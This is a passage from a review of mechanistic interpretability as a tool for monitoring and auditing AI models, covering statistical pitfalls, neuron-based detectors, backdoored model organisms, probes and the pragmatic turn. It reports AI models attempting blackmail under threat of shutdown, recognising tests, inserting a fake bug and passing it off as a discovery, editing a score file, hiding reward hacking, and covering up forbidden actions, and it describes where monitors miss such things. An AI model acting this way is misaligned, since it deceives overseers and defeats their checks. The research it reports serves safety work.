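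Searching through many neurons also produces false discoveries. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 23,000 of them would seem to correlate with a meaningless label by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that some directions in a BERT model with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a similar result from a 2009 study, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotions.

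Correcting for the number of tests removes such flukes. But a network with random weights still passes on a lot of information about its input, so a method can do much better than chance on a trained network and still do no better than it does on a random one. The paper therefore recommends repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights, to show how much of a result depends on training, and on a partly trained one, which can show when the result appears. It calls this test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations might all pass.

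A result should also hold when the sample changes. One entry in the 2025 competition recalculated each connection's score on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores did not keep a consistent sign. This and other changes to how it selected connections made it one of the best methods on the indirect-object task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, however, it did worse than attribution patching with altered prompts, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better).

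Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argued that the field has no shared rules for deciding which claim a result supports. More data can make the result more certain without settling that question. Information can be present in a model's activations without the model using it. Showing that an ablation changes the output doesn't establish what the ablated part does, and knowing what each part does doesn't establish how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues want separate evidence for each claim. They also want researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and to check which findings hold in other conditions or in separately trained networks.

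In one of their examples, from research on mice, neurons in both halves of a motor area are active while the mouse prepares a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the experiments indicate that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, much as backup heads in GPT-2 take over when researchers ablate the name movers. The first experiment alone might wrongly suggest that the silenced neurons were unimportant.

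These principles help researchers design experiments, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Two researchers could follow all of them and still disagree about whether 40 sentence pairs are enough.

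## Use in monitoring and investigating AI models

Another way to test a claim about neurons or subspaces is to use it in practice. If a set of neurons helps someone catch harmful text or work out why a model misbehaved, it is useful even if other explanations of the model remain possible. The test is then whether it works better than a simpler tool.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

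Most tools for detecting or controlling a model's behaviour need training; probes, for instance, need labelled examples. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the MLP neurons of open models could be used for the same purposes without training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that made them fire most strongly, automated descriptions, and Jacobian lens readings of their output vectors.

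The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron for explosives can respond to a paraphrase that contains none of the listed keywords, but it might also fire on a news report about clearing landmines. A trained classifier can learn to discount such reports. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when there are no labelled examples yet.

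In 2024, Anthropic compared learned features with raw activations as inputs to classifiers for text about biological weapons. The features had advantages in a few situations, but they added a lot of complexity, and raw activations were a strong baseline.

Shone and Dunlap also added neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Detection tests when a neuron fires and steering tests what its output vector does, but neither establishes that the neuron's own firing produces the behaviour on an ordinary prompt. A neuron with an output weight of 0 can be a perfect detector, and a researcher can add a neuron's output vector while the model processes text on which that neuron would never fire. Showing that the neuron's firing produces the behaviour requires ablating the neuron on prompts where the behaviour occurs.

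### Comparing a finetuned model with its original

Finetuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrower dataset. An auditor who has both versions can compare each neuron before and after finetuning, which is much easier than explaining either version on its own.

Shone and Dunlap did this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that others can practise finding the problem. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A third group had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods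 to look for them in the weights. They concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

These models may be easier to audit than a commercial one, because narrow training can leave a clear trace and months of training on mixed data may not. A list of neurons whose weights changed is also an incomplete explanation, since a neuron with unchanged weights can behave differently when an earlier part of the model has changed.

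Shone and Dunlap then studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A low score on a test of that knowledge can't show whether a model has lost the facts or still has them but no longer uses them to answer. Based on evidence from inside the models, most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

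### A blackmail test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens to investigate Anthropic's models. One test examines whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempts blackmail. The model works as an email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day.

Before the model had written anything, the lens's top words included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt, they also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had identified the situation as staged.

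Such words could be a by-product that doesn't affect what the model does. To test this, the Anthropic team picked 28 words and word fragments related to fakes, tests and simulations, all of which had appeared in the lens's readings of the prompts. They ablated the corresponding directions in the middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

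With the ablation, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs with the ablation (7%) and in none of the 180 without it. If the ablation had no effect and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in the ablated runs. The runs share six prompts, so they aren't fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

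A more serious alternative explanation is that the ablation damaged the model in general. The transcripts are evidence against this, because the ablated model still reasoned coherently, treated the shutdown as real, and in most runs declined on ethical grounds to blackmail anyone. But the only comparison for these rates is the intact model. Ablating 28 unrelated words would show how much of the change depends on these words in particular.

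The experiment is good evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on these directions. It doesn't show that the ablation removed every sign of a test from the model's activations. *no space like j space* assumes that a shallower, automatic form of evaluation awareness survives the ablation. If it does, the model might attempt blackmail at a rate other than 7% in a situation it believed was entirely real.

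### Reading transcripts from an audit

The team also applied the lens to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one transcript, the model looks for a bug in an operating-system kernel, fails to find one, and decides to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was among the lens's top words at the comma where the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another transcript, the model is supposed to improve a system's performance but edits the file of scores instead. The lens's words there included "manipulation" and "realistic".

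An audit of Claude Opus 4.5 better shows what an investigator can learn. The auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic, and the model ignored them in its reply. The reply alone did not show whether the model had overlooked the results or had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. The lens's top words at those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which supports the second explanation.

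Such readings need a baseline, though. Reading a 1,000-token transcript at 50 layers produces 50,000 lists of words, and an investigator who looks through all of them will probably find something suggestive. A word is stronger evidence if it appears at the moment of the decision, and stronger still if it rarely appears in comparable transcripts where nothing went wrong.

The team made that kind of comparison with two model organisms. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its creators trained it in three stages, first on invented documents about ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on coding problems, and finally with training to behave safely. The team compared the model after each stage with a version that had none of this training. They gave all four versions 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake",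 "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten.

These words were common in all three altered versions and almost absent in the fourth. They were already common after the first stage, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. A high count is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but weak evidence that it plans to cheat on the current request. The words may partly reflect what the documents were about.

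The second model organism had learned to give answers that would exploit biases in the reward models used to train it, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" or "bias" appeared consistently among the lens's top 25 words, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". The lens found neither word in an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens found neither in the altered one. However, the researchers knew which words to count, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them among more common words such as "assistant" and "chat".

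In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. AI agents with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. The tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and nothing explicitly requires the descriptions to be true. The researchers also used it in the Opus 4.6 audit, where they checked its findings with independent methods.

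### From one investigation to routine monitoring

A monitoring method can run on every conversation only if it takes little compute. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, and a probe needs even less, because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. It presents probes as a way to detect this behaviour in real time.

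Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests using probes as a first layer, with slower investigations of whatever they flag. Suppose a company runs a probe on a million transcripts, 100 of which contain sabotage, and the probe flags 10,000 transcripts, including 90 of the 100. The slower investigation then only has to cover 1% of the transcripts, but it can't find the ten cases of sabotage that the probe missed.

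A probe can detect sabotage without identifying the mechanism that produces it, because it just needs to find activity that reliably accompanies the sabotage. But a signal that only accompanies a behaviour may stop doing so on new tasks or after more training. This is less of a problem when the probe runs on the kind of text it was tested on.

### Training guided by the lens

The Jacobian lens researchers also tried to change a model's behaviour by changing what it would say about that behaviour. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on how to answer if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, but not on how to do the task. They then tested it on two benchmarks without interruptions. One measures whether the model admits to having made something up. In the other, the model receives a job description containing a hidden instruction to deceive, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger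 fees. Lower scores mean more honest answers.

After the training, words about ethics and reflection appeared more often in the lens's readings. The team ablated the directions for these words in both the original and trained models.

| Model | Fabrication score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained, words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

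On fabrication, the ablation shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so these directions account for most of the improvement. On deception, ablation made both the original and trained models less honest, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, leaving about three quarters of the benefit of training. The training worked on both benchmarks, but the proposed explanation fits fabrication much better than deception, a difference that the first two rows alone do not show.

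Even for fabrication, the ablation leaves most of the mechanism unexplained. It shows that honest answers depend on certain directions, but it doesn't identify the neurons and attention heads that write to those directions, or the later ones that turn them into an answer. The team says it has not found what causes a concept to enter this part of the model's activity. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the paper's findings on an open model. The replication makes the findings more credible but doesn't explain the rest of the mechanism.

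### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose a goal that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence, then measure progress on a task that stands in for that goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, and developing new ones only when those fail.

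The main example involves Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Subtracting a steering vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate to about 8%. This made the tests more informative without requiring anyone to understand how the model recognised them. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also uses this case.

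Google DeepMind's team was also disappointed with progress towards full explanations, including its own. It lists several obstacles. Learned dictionaries still leave substantial errors, and when one part of a model is ablated, other parts can compensate. Models designed to be easier to interpret remain too expensive at the largest scale. Current models also work through long chains of written reasoning and use outside tools, but most interpretability methods explain a single pass through the network. Between passes, the model picks each token partly at random, and gradients can't flow through that step.

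One response to the last problem is to test individual sentences in the model's written reasoning. Researchers can rerun the model 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the model reaches the right answer in each set. If the rate rises from 40% to 80%, that sentence matters. This intervention resembles an ablation, but it doesn't identify any neurons.

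In the announcement, Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and does not ask everyone to stop working on it. It does want such work to be judged by results on tasks instead of by low reconstruction error. A task can still test understanding. For example, a team that thinks it knows why a model resists being shut down can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the resistance. Google DeepMind also warns that a task can mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

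Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

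Mechanistic interpretability is useful for monitoring partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what led to those actions without waiting for a complete theory of the model.

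### What would still need a complete account

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability was urgent. He hoped it might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) and describe what dangerous knowledge a model has. Some of the benefits he described need more than current interpretability tools provide. He also argued that companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour.

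Those are claims about everything a model might do. One well-chosen direction can reveal a problem, but failing to find such a direction doesn't prove that there is no problem. Google DeepMind accepts this and chooses goals that don't need complete explanations. It wants evidence about whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The Anthropic team likewise doesn't claim that monitoring with the Jacobian lens is sufficient, since some behaviour may not involve the directions the lens finds.

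If sceptics such as Jacob Hilton are right about how little people understand the best models, a complete account is very far away. Bushnaq and colleagues are working towards one by splitting up a model's weights. Their results on a small model fall far short of that goal, but their approach defines what a complete account would have to achieve.

Cammarata is more optimistic and doesn't think researchers need a new decomposition first. He argues for studying the network's own neurons and circuits through many experiments, which AI agents can now run at scale, instead of extracting a long list of hypothetical features. Tigges and colleagues likewise argue for studying neurons rather than a learned substitute for them.

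If they are right, researchers would not have to train learned dictionaries or accept their errors. Shone and Dunlap's results support part of this argument, since neurons worked as tools without a second network. The other obstacles on Google DeepMind's list would remain. Even if every neuron had a clear label, backup parts could hide the effect of an ablation, and an explanation of one pass through the network would cover only one token of a long chain of reasoning.
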